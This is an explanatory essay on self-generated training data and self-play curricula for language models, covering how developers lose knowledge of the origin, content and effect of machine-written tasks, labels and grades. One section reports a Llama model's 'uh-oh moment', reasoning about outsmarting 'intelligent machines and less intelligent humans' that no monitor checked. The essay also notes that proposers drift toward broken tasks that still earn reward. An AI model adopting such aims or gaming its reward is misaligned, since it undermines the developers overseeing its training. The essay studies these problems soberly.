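# Self-generated training data and self-play curricula: what developers stop knowing about their models, and what can be recovered

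## What do developers know about training data, and what changes when a model writes it?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from examples, called training data, to produce text. People used to write nearly all of this data. At first it was existing web pages, books and code, and later it also included questions and answers that AI companies paid for. Now models write a good part of it too. Data written by a model is usually called synthetic data. It is self-generated if it comes from the model being trained or an earlier version of that model, but it may also come from a different model. The model that writes the data is called the generator.

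Developers train on model-written data largely because they are short of human-written data. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, argue that most of the good sources are running out and that human supervision brings diminishing returns. But whatever the quality of the new data, a developer who neither wrote nor commissioned an example knows less about it, and so about what went into the model. How much less depends on which parts of the work the model does.

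### What each stage of training consumes

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage of training along with the finished models. The figures here come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, mostly from crawled sources. A shorter run of 100 billion tokens followed, with more mathematics and code. At this point a model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. All the training that turns it into one is called post-training.

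Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate finished answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes each training example as a question, a worked chain of reasoning and an answer. Training raises the probability of the reasoning and the answer given the question. Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger Olmo 3 model on about 2.25 million such examples. The questions came from existing collections, some of them already machine-written, and other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the reasoning and the answers. Ettinger and colleagues then added 200,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer from a large model and a worse answer from a deliberately weak model.

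The data for reinforcement learning are questions and a means of scoring answers, with no need for worked reasoning. The model writes its own attempts at each question, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. Olmo 3's "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, had 104,869 questions for this stage. About a fifth were general chat, where no program can check the answer, so another language model gave a score between 0 and 1.

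The attempts are also training data, and the model being trained wrote all of them, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning therefore normally involves some self-generated data, even when people choose every question.

### Four things to know about an example

Take a problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic questions that OpenAI released in 2021. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? (Six.)

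A developer can know four things about a training question: its origin (where it came from), its content (what it says), its purpose (why it is in the training set) and its effect (what a model learns from it). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, could know most of these about their dataset. They hired contractors to write math problems, first through Upwork, a freelancing site, and then through the data company Surge AI. They had other contractors solve every problem again, and repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. When they rechecked a smaller batch, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of it. They also knew the purpose of the problems. They wanted questions that took two to eight steps, varied in wording, and were difficult but not impossible for the models of the day, with solutions in ordinary language.

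Cobbe and colleagues ran an experiment to learn about the data's effect. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of test problems after training on the worked solutions, but only 5.2% after training to give the final answer directly. This result describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't show what the problem about Beth's cookies contributed.

Adding even a whole dataset can have effects that developers don't expect. While choosing data for fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues added one category at a time to a base set of 100,000 examples. A batch of machine-written exercises in following precise instructions nearly doubled the score on a test of that skill, from 35.7 to 70.4. With the same batch added, the score on one coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0, while the score on another hardly changed. Some of that drop may be noise. If it is real, it is a side effect, a change in behaviour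 outside the subject of the data that caused it, and no one would have guessed it from reading the exercises.

Suppose a model had written the question about Beth, word for word. Its content would be the same, and so would its effect, because training uses only the text. But its origin would be a generator and a prompt. Developers would have no contractor to ask, and no easy way to tell which of the generator's trillions of training tokens the cookies came from, or whether the generator copied the whole problem. They could learn the purpose from the prompt if someone had kept it. And because developers usually generate many questions at once, say fifty thousand, they know the content only as far as they sample it.

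In 2021, a developer who paid people to write questions could still receive some written by a model. To help the GSM8K contractors, Cobbe and colleagues gave them seed questions written by GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, and allowed them to submit those questions unchanged.

### The jobs that pass to the model

Models take over the production of training data from people in three steps: a model writes examples to a human's specification, a model chooses its own tasks, and a model supplies the answers or the grades. Training runs do not always follow this order, and they often combine two steps.

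When a model writes the training data, developers know less about its origin and content. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is the standard early example. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand as seed data, to give the generator examples to start from. They then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 also wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction. A filter dropped any instruction worded too similarly to one already in the pool, along with those mentioning images or graphs, which the model could not handle. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

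One member of Wang and colleagues' team read 200 of the instances, about one in 400. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, the answer was acceptable in 58%, and every part was sound in 54%. For the rest of the data, the team relied on software that counted verbs and their objects. Training on the data still raised the model's score for overlap with reference answers on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model that had learned from human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to most of the faulty examples being in the right format or partly right. That is plausible, and it means a reader cannot predict the data's effect on a model just by counting errors.

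A generator can also put things into the data that developers didn't ask for. Ettinger and colleagues wanted reasoning about mathematics, code and everyday requests. Their generators also produced mentions of other AI developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. The team caught this material because they thought to look for it, and they had to filter it out before they could use the data.

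Purpose mostly survives this step. Someone wrote the specification and can say what the batch is for, if not what each example is for. (Self-Instruct is a slightly awkward case, since GPT-3 also picked the topics and supplied the answers. But people fixed the seeds, the format and the filters, and the tasks did not adapt to the model's progress.)

When the model chooses what to practise on, developers no longer know the specific purpose of each task in the training data. In a self-play curriculum, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them, with one model often playing both parts, and the tasks change as the solver improves. Each task is included because it scored well under a formula the developers wrote. They know the general policy, such as that tasks should be difficult but possible, but not why it led to a particular task rather than another. They also know less about the content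 of the data, because the tasks do not exist until training is under way and nobody can read them beforehand.

Developers can use seed data to keep some control over the subjects a model writes about. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests for each of a range of set-ups, and mapped the results against the 175 Self-Instruct seeds. Without seeds, different models produced markedly different collections, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the models' pretraining. With seeds, the requests moved closer to the seeds under all four methods they tried, and in most cases also covered a wider range. A map of 1,000 requests is weak evidence about a long training run, but it suggests that when a developer supplies no seeds, the generator's pretraining determines the subjects.

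The remaining job is deciding which answers count as correct. A pseudo-label is an answer that a model supplied and that training treats as correct, so a developer who reads the example can no longer assume the answer is true. Yu and colleagues mention a common version in which the solver's most frequent answer becomes the label, so training can reinforce an answer that is consistent but wrong. A model may instead supply the grade, sometimes on its own work, which is called self-reward.

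Developers know less here about what the training data contains, and their knowledge of its effect weakens even more. With a verifier, they can at least state what earns a reward, even if the verifier is crude. Cobbe and colleagues noted, for example, that checking only the final number lets through solutions that reach it by bad reasoning. With a model as judge, developers know which model it is and what instructions they gave it, but not every feature of an answer that raises its score. Training will push the solver towards those features, including the ones developers don't know about.

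### Why self-play in Go cost so little

Self-play is much older than language models, and for most of its history it raised no such worries. Arthur Samuel published a paper on learning checkers this way in 1959, and Gerald Tesauro published one on backgammon in 1995. The most famous case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random play. It learned Go from 21 million games against itself and chess from 44 million, so no one could have read more than a small fraction of them.

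The method is short enough to give whole. For each position a neural network outputs move probabilities p and a prediction v of the final result. A search through possible continuations gives a better set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules give the actual result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

so that the prediction moves towards the result and the network's moves towards the search's moves. (The last term only keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large.)

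The developers still understood what this self-generated data was, despite its scale, because people had written the rules and the win condition before the first game. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules among the things they gave the program, which used it to work out positions, end games and score them. Each of the 21 million Go games was therefore a sequence of legal moves with a correct result, and all of them served to make the program better at winning, a task that stayed the same throughout training. Developers could not foresee the style of play, and had to check afterwards which human openings the program had rediscovered. But everything it learned was about a board game, and they could test it in a match against another program.

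Earlier in 2017, in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues had already replaced the fixed task with tasks the agent sets itself. They split one agent into two, Alice and Bob. Alice does something in a small simulated world and stops. Bob must then undo it, or repeat it from where Alice started. Bob's reward is −γt_B and Alice's is γ·max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_B is Bob's time, t_A is Alice's, and γ is a scaling constant. Alice gains when something quick for her is slow for Bob, so her best policy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. As Bob learns, the tasks get harder without a person choosing them.

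This is a self-play curriculum in which Alice proposes tasks and Bob tries to solve them. It was easy to follow because the world was small. In one experiment, the world was a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, so Alice could only set tasks involving those, and comparing two states of the maze showed whether Bob had succeeded. The method worked only where actions were reversible or the environment could be reset.

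A language model that proposes tasks in words can set a far wider range of tasks than self-play in Go allowed. Wang and colleagues had shown by 2022 that a model could produce tens of thousands of tasks, and from 2025 researchers combined that ability with the proposer and solver of self-play. Zhao and colleagues have a single model invent small programming problems and solve them, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. People wrote the interpreter, as they wrote the rules of Go, and it checks answers without a model's opinion, but it does not fix the task as those rules did. Yu and colleagues found that most self-play research on language models stays in fields where a program can check the work, mainly mathematics and code. No such program exists for creative writing or scientific hypotheses, so a developer who wants self-play there needs another source of grades, at present usually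 another model.

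## How does a model set its own training tasks?

Zhao and colleagues call their system, in which one model both sets and solves small Python problems, the Absolute Zero Reasoner. It is a good one to follow step by step, because people wrote almost none of the tasks it practised on and its developers published the whole procedure, prompts included. ("Zero" refers only to the tasks. The team started from Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which had already learned from a vast amount of existing text.)

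### One cycle of training

Zhao and colleagues gave the model a single program that returns its input. The model used it to write an initial set of tasks before training began.

At each step, the training software picks six tasks at random from a collection of past tasks and shows them to the model, with instructions to write something different. The model writes a program and an input for it, and Python runs the program. The software discards the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned module (such as those for random numbers and dates) or gives a different result on a second run. Otherwise the program's output becomes the correct answer. The software adds the task to the collection immediately, even if it later earns no reward, so it can serve as an example for future proposals.

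The same model now attempts the task as solver. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1. The proposer's reward depends on how many of eight attempts at the task succeed. Training then compares each reward with the average for that role and type of task, and makes outputs that scored above it more likely. Both roles share one set of weights, so practice at writing tasks also changes the model that solves them. The next step starts with a slightly different model and a larger stock of tasks.

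There are three types of task, and one program from the paper illustrates them all. It takes a list of whole numbers, replaces each one (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. For the list [1, 2, 3], it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3], and must predict the output.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 4, and must find an input that produces it. [1, 2, 3] is correct, but so is [4]. The verifier accepts either, because it runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
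- In induction, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and must write the program. Here the proposer takes a program already in the stock, writes ten inputs for it and adds a message to the solver. The solver sees half of the pairs, and its program must get the hidden ones right too. (The message in this case was little help. It asked the solver to work out the rule.)

Each step calls for 64 proposals of each type, so a run of 500 steps produces up to 96,000 of them.

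The training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 across three coding benchmarks, and from 23.9 to 39.1 across six mathematics benchmarks. Its overall average was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size that had trained on human-curated problems. The gain in mathematics was a side effect, since all the practice was on Python programs. Someone who had read the tasks might have guessed that mathematics would improve, but probably not that it would improve three times as much as coding.

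### What the proposer earns

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward r in the Absolute Zero Reasoner is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver never gets right in eight attempts earns 0. One success earns 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, four successes earn 0.5, and eight earn 0. Zhao and colleagues' formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

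Chance softens this somewhat, because a very hard task will often get no successes in only eight attempts and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is largest when p is about 0.26. So over a long run the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, reward the proposer differently. Their formula is 1 − 2|v − 0.5|, where v is again the solver's success rate, and it peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. For eight attempts, the two formulas compare like this:

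| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero Reasoner | Skill Self-Play (valid tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A flawed task can have a middling success rate. Suppose a question has two defensible answers and the proposer has marked only one of them as correct. A solver that picks each answer half the time will score 0.5, and the proposer will receive the full reward for a broken question. Huang and colleagues warn that a proposer trained on difficulty alone often drifts into writing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so they add a filter that sets the reward to zero unless the task is valid. A valid task must have the right format and pass checks written for its type, and the solver's most common answer must match the proposer's. Zhao and colleagues had less need of such a filter because Python computes the answer. The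 filter also discards sound questions that the solver usually gets wrong, because they look the same as questions with faulty answers.

Knowing the formula does not tell a developer how hard the tasks actually were. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary self-play with a version in which the proposer works from "skills", reusable packages of instructions, examples and checks. The ideal success rate was 0.5. Tasks written with skills averaged about 0.57, but ordinary self-play drifted to 0.70, which means that the proposer was mostly setting tasks the solver could already do. (The model also writes and revises most of the skills, about 20 new ones per round, so here even the guidance is largely machine-written.)

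Rewarding the proposer may also matter less than showing it varied past tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they trained both roles but replaced the six past tasks in the proposer's prompt with a fixed prompt, the score fell to 43.8. These results cover one model and one set of benchmarks, but they suggest that much of the curriculum's value came from tasks the model would have written without proposer training, given varied examples.

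### What developers still decide

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's developers chose the task format, verifier, reward and starting model, but not the topic, wording, difficulty or timing of any task.

The developers had some influence over the topics through their instructions to the proposer. These suggest data structures such as trees, queues and graphs, and methods such as recursion and dynamic programming. They also describe the result as "meant to be an I.Q. test". The prompts are a good place to start when explaining why the tasks look as they do, because people wrote them and they are short enough to read.

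The model still put things into the tasks that no one had asked for. Some programs contained comments explaining the code, and others declared variables that could give away the answer. Both looked like flaws, so Zhao and colleagues tried removing each, but performance dropped both times and they left them in. One explanation they offer is that the comments were the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver, and that the hints made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Someone cleaning this dataset by hand would probably have removed both the comments and the variables, and made the training worse.

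The loop also determined the difficulty and order of the tasks. The programs grew more complex as training went on, although the reward did not include complexity. Zhao and colleagues also tried starting from human-written problems from LeetCode, a coding-practice site. That model did better on coding at first but plateaued at about the same level as the original, and it did worse on mathematics. Choosing the first tasks therefore gave them some influence over the outcome, but they could not easily have predicted the effect.

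### Where the topics come from, and why they narrow

Yu and colleagues' comparison suggested that a generator without seeds draws its subjects from its pretraining. They also measured how varied its requests are, using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. For 1,000 requests, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 1,000 if they have nothing in common. Of the models they tested without seed data, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most varied requests, scoring 12.0 and 11.1 on 1,000 requests each. The 175 hand-written tasks from Self-Instruct score 20.0.

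Seeds increased variety considerably, but the amount depended on how the generator used them. Showing the model a few seeds to continue from, or having it rework one seed at a time, gave about the same variety as the seeds themselves. Drawing on the whole seed collection gave 29.1, the highest score in the comparison. The scores depend on the software that judges how similar two requests are, and the Self-Instruct team presumably wanted varied seeds, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Surprisingly, though, 1,000 requests from a leading model were less varied than 175 tasks from one research group.

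Those figures are for a generator that isn't learning. In self-play the proposer also trains on its own successes, so it becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of task that earn reward, and the range of tasks can shrink. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked this in R-Zero, a method that uses no human examples and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Diversity, measured by pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose again, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more different word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, mainly because of their length. A developer who watched only the diversity and difficulty curves would have thought training was going well.

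Measures of diversity rose during the Absolute Zero Reasoner's training, so narrowing is not inevitable. These measures compare the structure of each program with the examples the proposer had just seen, and count how often the same answer recurs, so they are weak evidence of variety in subject matter. Still, telling the proposer to write something different and drawing its examples from the whole stock of tasks both seem to have helped. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent tasks instead, they saw signs of collapse.

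People often discuss this narrowing together with model collapse, the decline that can follow when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases disappear first, because if a model slightly under-produces something unusual, the next model has fewer examples of it to train on and produces even fewer. Errors also accumulate. Huang and colleagues count collapse among the dangers of open-ended self-play, citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2025). The severe form currently looks avoidable, since it appears when each generation's output replaces all the earlier data, and much less when the original data is kept.

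Self-play is somewhat different because the solver doesn't learn to imitate the tasks and a verifier can reject wrong answers, so errors have less chance to build up. But a verifier cannot bring back a subject that the proposer has stopped writing about. Researchers usually report a plateau rather than a ruined model. In one example from Yu, Mou and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on its own selected answers improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds. Further rounds added little or made it slightly worse.

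### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of a training run, Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that it should design a ludicrously convoluted Python function whose output would be extremely hard to work out. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and cited it as a reason such systems still need oversight.

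The passage is less strange when read with the proposer's prompt, which calls for a program whose result is difficult to predict and mentions a "test subject" who will have to work it out. The model seems to be restating this assignment in a grandiose style. Nothing in the paper suggests that the model then did anything hostile or that the resulting task was more than a confusing piece of code, and one printed example from a fairly weak model is poor evidence that the model had a goal.

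It is better evidence about the training process. The proposer's reward depends on whether the program runs and how often the solver succeeds. Nothing in the system checked the reasoning that came before a task, so the task could earn a high reward whatever that reasoning contained, and the update would then make both more likely.

Zhao and colleagues report several such passages, all from the Llama model, but describe no monitor or systematic search, so it is unclear how they found them. Presumably someone was reading the output. The paper therefore offers no way to estimate how common these passages were, or whether the Qwen models produced any that no one read.

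### Keeping a human anchor

One response to drift is to put some human material back. R-Few, a method from Yu, Liang and colleagues, uses 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a set that researchers mined from the web. The proposer receives zero to five of these questions each time it writes. The solver trains on the human questions alongside the machine-written tasks, concentrating on those of medium difficulty.

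SPICE, a 2025 method by Bo Liu and colleagues, anchors the tasks to documents instead. The proposer writes each question from a text in a large collection, and the correct answer comes from that text. Its reward is highest when about half the solver's answers are right. Yu, Liang and colleagues compared average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, for two sizes of Qwen3 model:

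| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The anchored methods beat the unanchored ones at both sizes, and the larger model trained with 5% of the human data scored slightly higher than the one trained with all of it. We can't tell from the table whether R-Few or SPICE is better. The gap between them is small, and which one scores higher depends on model size. The SPICE and Absolute Zero scores also come from the SPICE paper, not from new runs under the same conditions.

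The anchors also help a developer know what is in the data. A person could read 2,300 questions in a few weeks. The length and diversity of the machine-written questions stayed steady with R-Few but not with R-Zero. The choice of anchor also had a fairly predictable effect. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took the human questions from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field. With SPICE, a developer who keeps the right records can trace each question to a document, which recovers part of the information about its origin.

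*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a search engine as the anchor and no human-written questions. The proposer searches Wikipedia and writes questions whose answers the retrieved passages should support. The reward again favours tasks that are barely solvable. With five attempts, one success earns the maximum of 1, two earn 0.75, and none or five earn nothing, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. The developers also set the ratio of questions needing a single lookup to those needing two, three and four linked lookups at 4:3:2:1.

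On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6% exact matches, against 32.7% for Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-annotated questions. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.2%, against 38.4% for Search-R1. Its score peaked in the second round and fell to 36.0% in the third, so the search engine did not remove the plateau. Yue and colleagues say their safeguards reduce wrong or ambiguous answers but do not eliminate them.

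Other systems from 2026 build the developers' content preferences into the proposer's reward. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes optimisation problems like those businesses use for planning and scheduling, and standard optimisation software checks them. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems with a rich structure, such as constraints that share variables, and this worked better than a reward based on the success rate. In *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to reason about images that it creates by writing code. The proposer loses reward when more than half of a batch shows the same kind of content, such as charts, or when its captions and questions resemble many others.

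It isn't clear how much such penalties help. Zhao and colleagues tried rewarding diversity and saw no significant difference in performance, though they did not report whether the range of subjects changed. The penalties can also be small. In MM-Zero, overusing a kind of image lowers the proposer's reward by at most 0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1.5, so a proposer could keep writing about charts and still score well.

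## What happens when the model also supplies the answers and the grades?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner could rely on Python for correct answers. Most questions in ordinary language, including most maths problems, come with no program that can answer them. A model then has to supply the answer, and training rewards that answer whether or not it is true.

### Labelling by majority vote

*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), is the method that many later systems copy. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer's prompt calls for new competition maths problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Each round then goes as follows:

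1. The proposer trains for five steps. It earns most for questions where about half of the solver's ten answers agree.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions.
3. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The software keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. An attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

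Suppose the proposer asks how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each zero requires a factor of 5 and a factor of 2, and there are more 2s than 5s, so the number of 5s determines the answer. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) have two factors of 5, so the answer is 24. Six of the solver's ten attempts leave out the extra 5s and give 20, three give 24, and one gives 22.

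The label is therefore 20. Six is between three and seven, so the question goes into the training set. A question like this also earns the proposer 1 − 2|0.6 − 0.5| = 0.8 out of 1, before any penalty for repetition. If three of the solver's next five attempts give 20 and two give 24, the wrong attempts each earn 1 and the right ones earn 0. The average is 0.6, so training makes the wrong reasoning more likely and the right reasoning less likely.

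The filter in step 4 is partly meant to prevent this. Huang, Yu and colleagues point out that when very few answers agree, the question is often ambiguous or the label unreliable. But the filter also removes questions where eight or more answers agree, which is where the vote is usually most trustworthy. The solver trains on the remaining questions, whose labels can rest on three answers out of ten.

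### How often the labels are wrong

To estimate how accurate the labels were, Huang, Yu and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed were always right. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Another check, with Google's Gemini as the referee, gave lower figures.

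| Round | Labels right, GPT-4o | Labels right, Gemini | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 210 to 290 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 310 to 438 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 370 to 512 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 578 | 46.5 |

By the third round the referees' figures are 14 points apart, which is too much to be sampling error. Either the referees grade differently or their samples differ. Both referees are models, and GPT-4o makes mistakes on competition problems, so some of the labels judged wrong may be right. Both series fall steadily, so I would trust the direction more than any single figure.

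The maths score kept rising for three rounds anyway. One likely reason is that a vote is more accurate than a single attempt. On the third round's questions, the solver's single answers matched GPT-4o's 45% to 51% of the time, depending on the checkpoint, while the voted labels matched 63% of the time. So on average, training moved the solver towards better answers than it was giving.

There may be a limit to how far this training can go. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) analyses an idealised version of it and proves, under fairly strong assumptions, that the accuracy of a single attempt moves towards the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. The guarantee does not cover answers the starting model could never produce. In this analysis, the most common answer to each question also stays the same, so a solver that starts out favouring 20 zeros would give that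 answer more consistently with training.

Huang, Yu and colleagues found that using one model both to write the questions and to answer them made the labels worse. Label accuracy, as graded by Gemini, fell from 63.4% to 32.6% by the third round. They suspect the solver was overconfident because the questions came from its own weights. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, Python would catch a mistake shared by both roles.

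For human marking, the best evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, had people check answers to 500 machine-written questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. They compared three ways of getting the answer:

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Wrong answers per 1,000 kept |
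|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five attempts | 92.0% | 236 |
| A model judge choosing among the same five | 90.8% | 178 |
| A program working from a checked description of the image | 76.0% | 56 |

In the third method, a model first turns the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects or a table of a chart's values. A fixed program, written by people, then generates a question from the record and computes the answer, and the model confirms each fact the program used. The model can still misread the image, so the program is only a partial outside check, but it removed about three quarters of the errors. The method also discarded more questions.

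### Why the labels got better in EasyRL

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*. Their method, EasyRL, starts with 2,000 fairly easy maths problems with known answers and 18,000 harder problems whose answers the model doesn't see. The model trains on the easy problems first, then attempts each hard problem more than once. If its attempts agree, it accepts the answer as a label. If they disagree somewhat, it reviews its answers and tries to settle on one. It leaves the most uncertain problems for a later round. The accuracy of the labels across the hard problems rose in each of three rounds, for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

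EasyRL's results are more compatible with R-Zero's than they seem. EasyRL's problems came from a fixed existing collection, so a model that improves will label more of them correctly. R-Zero's solver also improved on fixed questions, with its accuracy on the first round's questions rising from 48% before training to 61% after three rounds. R-Zero's labels became less accurate because the proposer kept moving to harder questions, where the solver's vote was less reliable. A developer who measures label accuracy on one fixed set would miss this decline.

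EasyRL also selects in nearly the opposite direction. It accepts the answers its model gives consistently, while R-Zero discards questions once eight of ten answers agree. And the 2,000 known answers stay in the training mix in every round, so some of the reward always depends on the truth. (R-Few's human questions also come with known answers, but Yu, Liang and colleagues still label its machine-written questions by majority vote.)

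Agreement is still weak protection against a mistake the model makes often. If a solver gives the wrong answer, 20 zeros, 60% of the time and the correct answer, 24 zeros, 30% of the time, two independent attempts will both give 20 in 36% of cases and both give 24 in only 9%, so attempts that agree on this problem are usually wrong.

### When a model gives the grades

Voting works only if answers are short enough to match. Ten essays on the same subject will all be different, so a method for open-ended writing needs a judge. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues made the model its own judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest. If the model overrates confident prose, its training data will favour it too.

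*J-Zero*, by Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), is a recent descendant designed to avoid this circle. It has a proposer, a solver and a separate judge, and all three keep training. The judge scores the solver's responses; high scores increase the solver's reward, and low scores increase the proposer's. The judge is a reward model that other developers had already trained to score responses, so the system doesn't quite start from nothing.

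The judge then learns from pairs of responses in which one is supposed to be better because of how the system made it. In one kind of pair, the solver's response counts as better than the proposer's response to the same task, since only the solver trains to answer well. In the other, the proposer splits the task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. This combined response counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single go. For a task x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training reduces

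−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

where J is the judge's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss gets smaller as the preferred response scores further above the other. The judge's own scores play no part in deciding which response is preferred.

Chu and colleagues then tested whether the supposedly better response in each pair was better. They had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, compare every pair in both orders, and left out ties. Claude picked the supposedly better response in 87.9% of the solver-against-proposer pairs at first and about 66% later. For the combined-response pairs, the figure was only 21.1% in the first round, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached roughly 70% to 80%.

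These percentages are not comparable with R-Zero's, because a random guess at a maths answer is almost always wrong, while a coin toss picks the better of two responses half the time. So 66% is only 16 points above chance, and 21.1% is well below it. By Claude's judgement, about 790 of every 1,000 combined-response pairs in the first round trained the judge to prefer the worse response. Chu and colleagues explain that splitting a task helps only once the solver can reliably do the parts. That is reasonable, but the design depends on the combined response being better from the start, and only the outside check showed that it wasn't.

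Even so, the system improved for all ten rounds. The smaller model's average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 16.4 with a fixed judge. Removing the combined-response pairs lowered the final score to 18.7, so they helped overall despite their poor start.

Developers have a harder time keeping their knowledge of a judge up to date when it keeps learning than when it is fixed, because they can study a fixed judge once and expect it to apply the same standard throughout. In J-Zero, the judge that graded the tenth round had learned from nine rounds of machine-written pairs, so developers can't learn much about those grades by testing the original judge. Chu and colleagues found, however, that the trained judge scored better on an independent test of reward models, which is reassuring about its general quality.

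### What model judges prefer

Yu, Mou and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples, 50 for each of three biases. A judge with a length bias picks the longer response even when it is worse. Formatting bias is the same weakness for headings, lists and similar features, and tone bias is a weakness for confident or professional-sounding language. The team tried nine models, with and without a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain. Averaged over the nine, the judges picked the better response this often:

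| Bias | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

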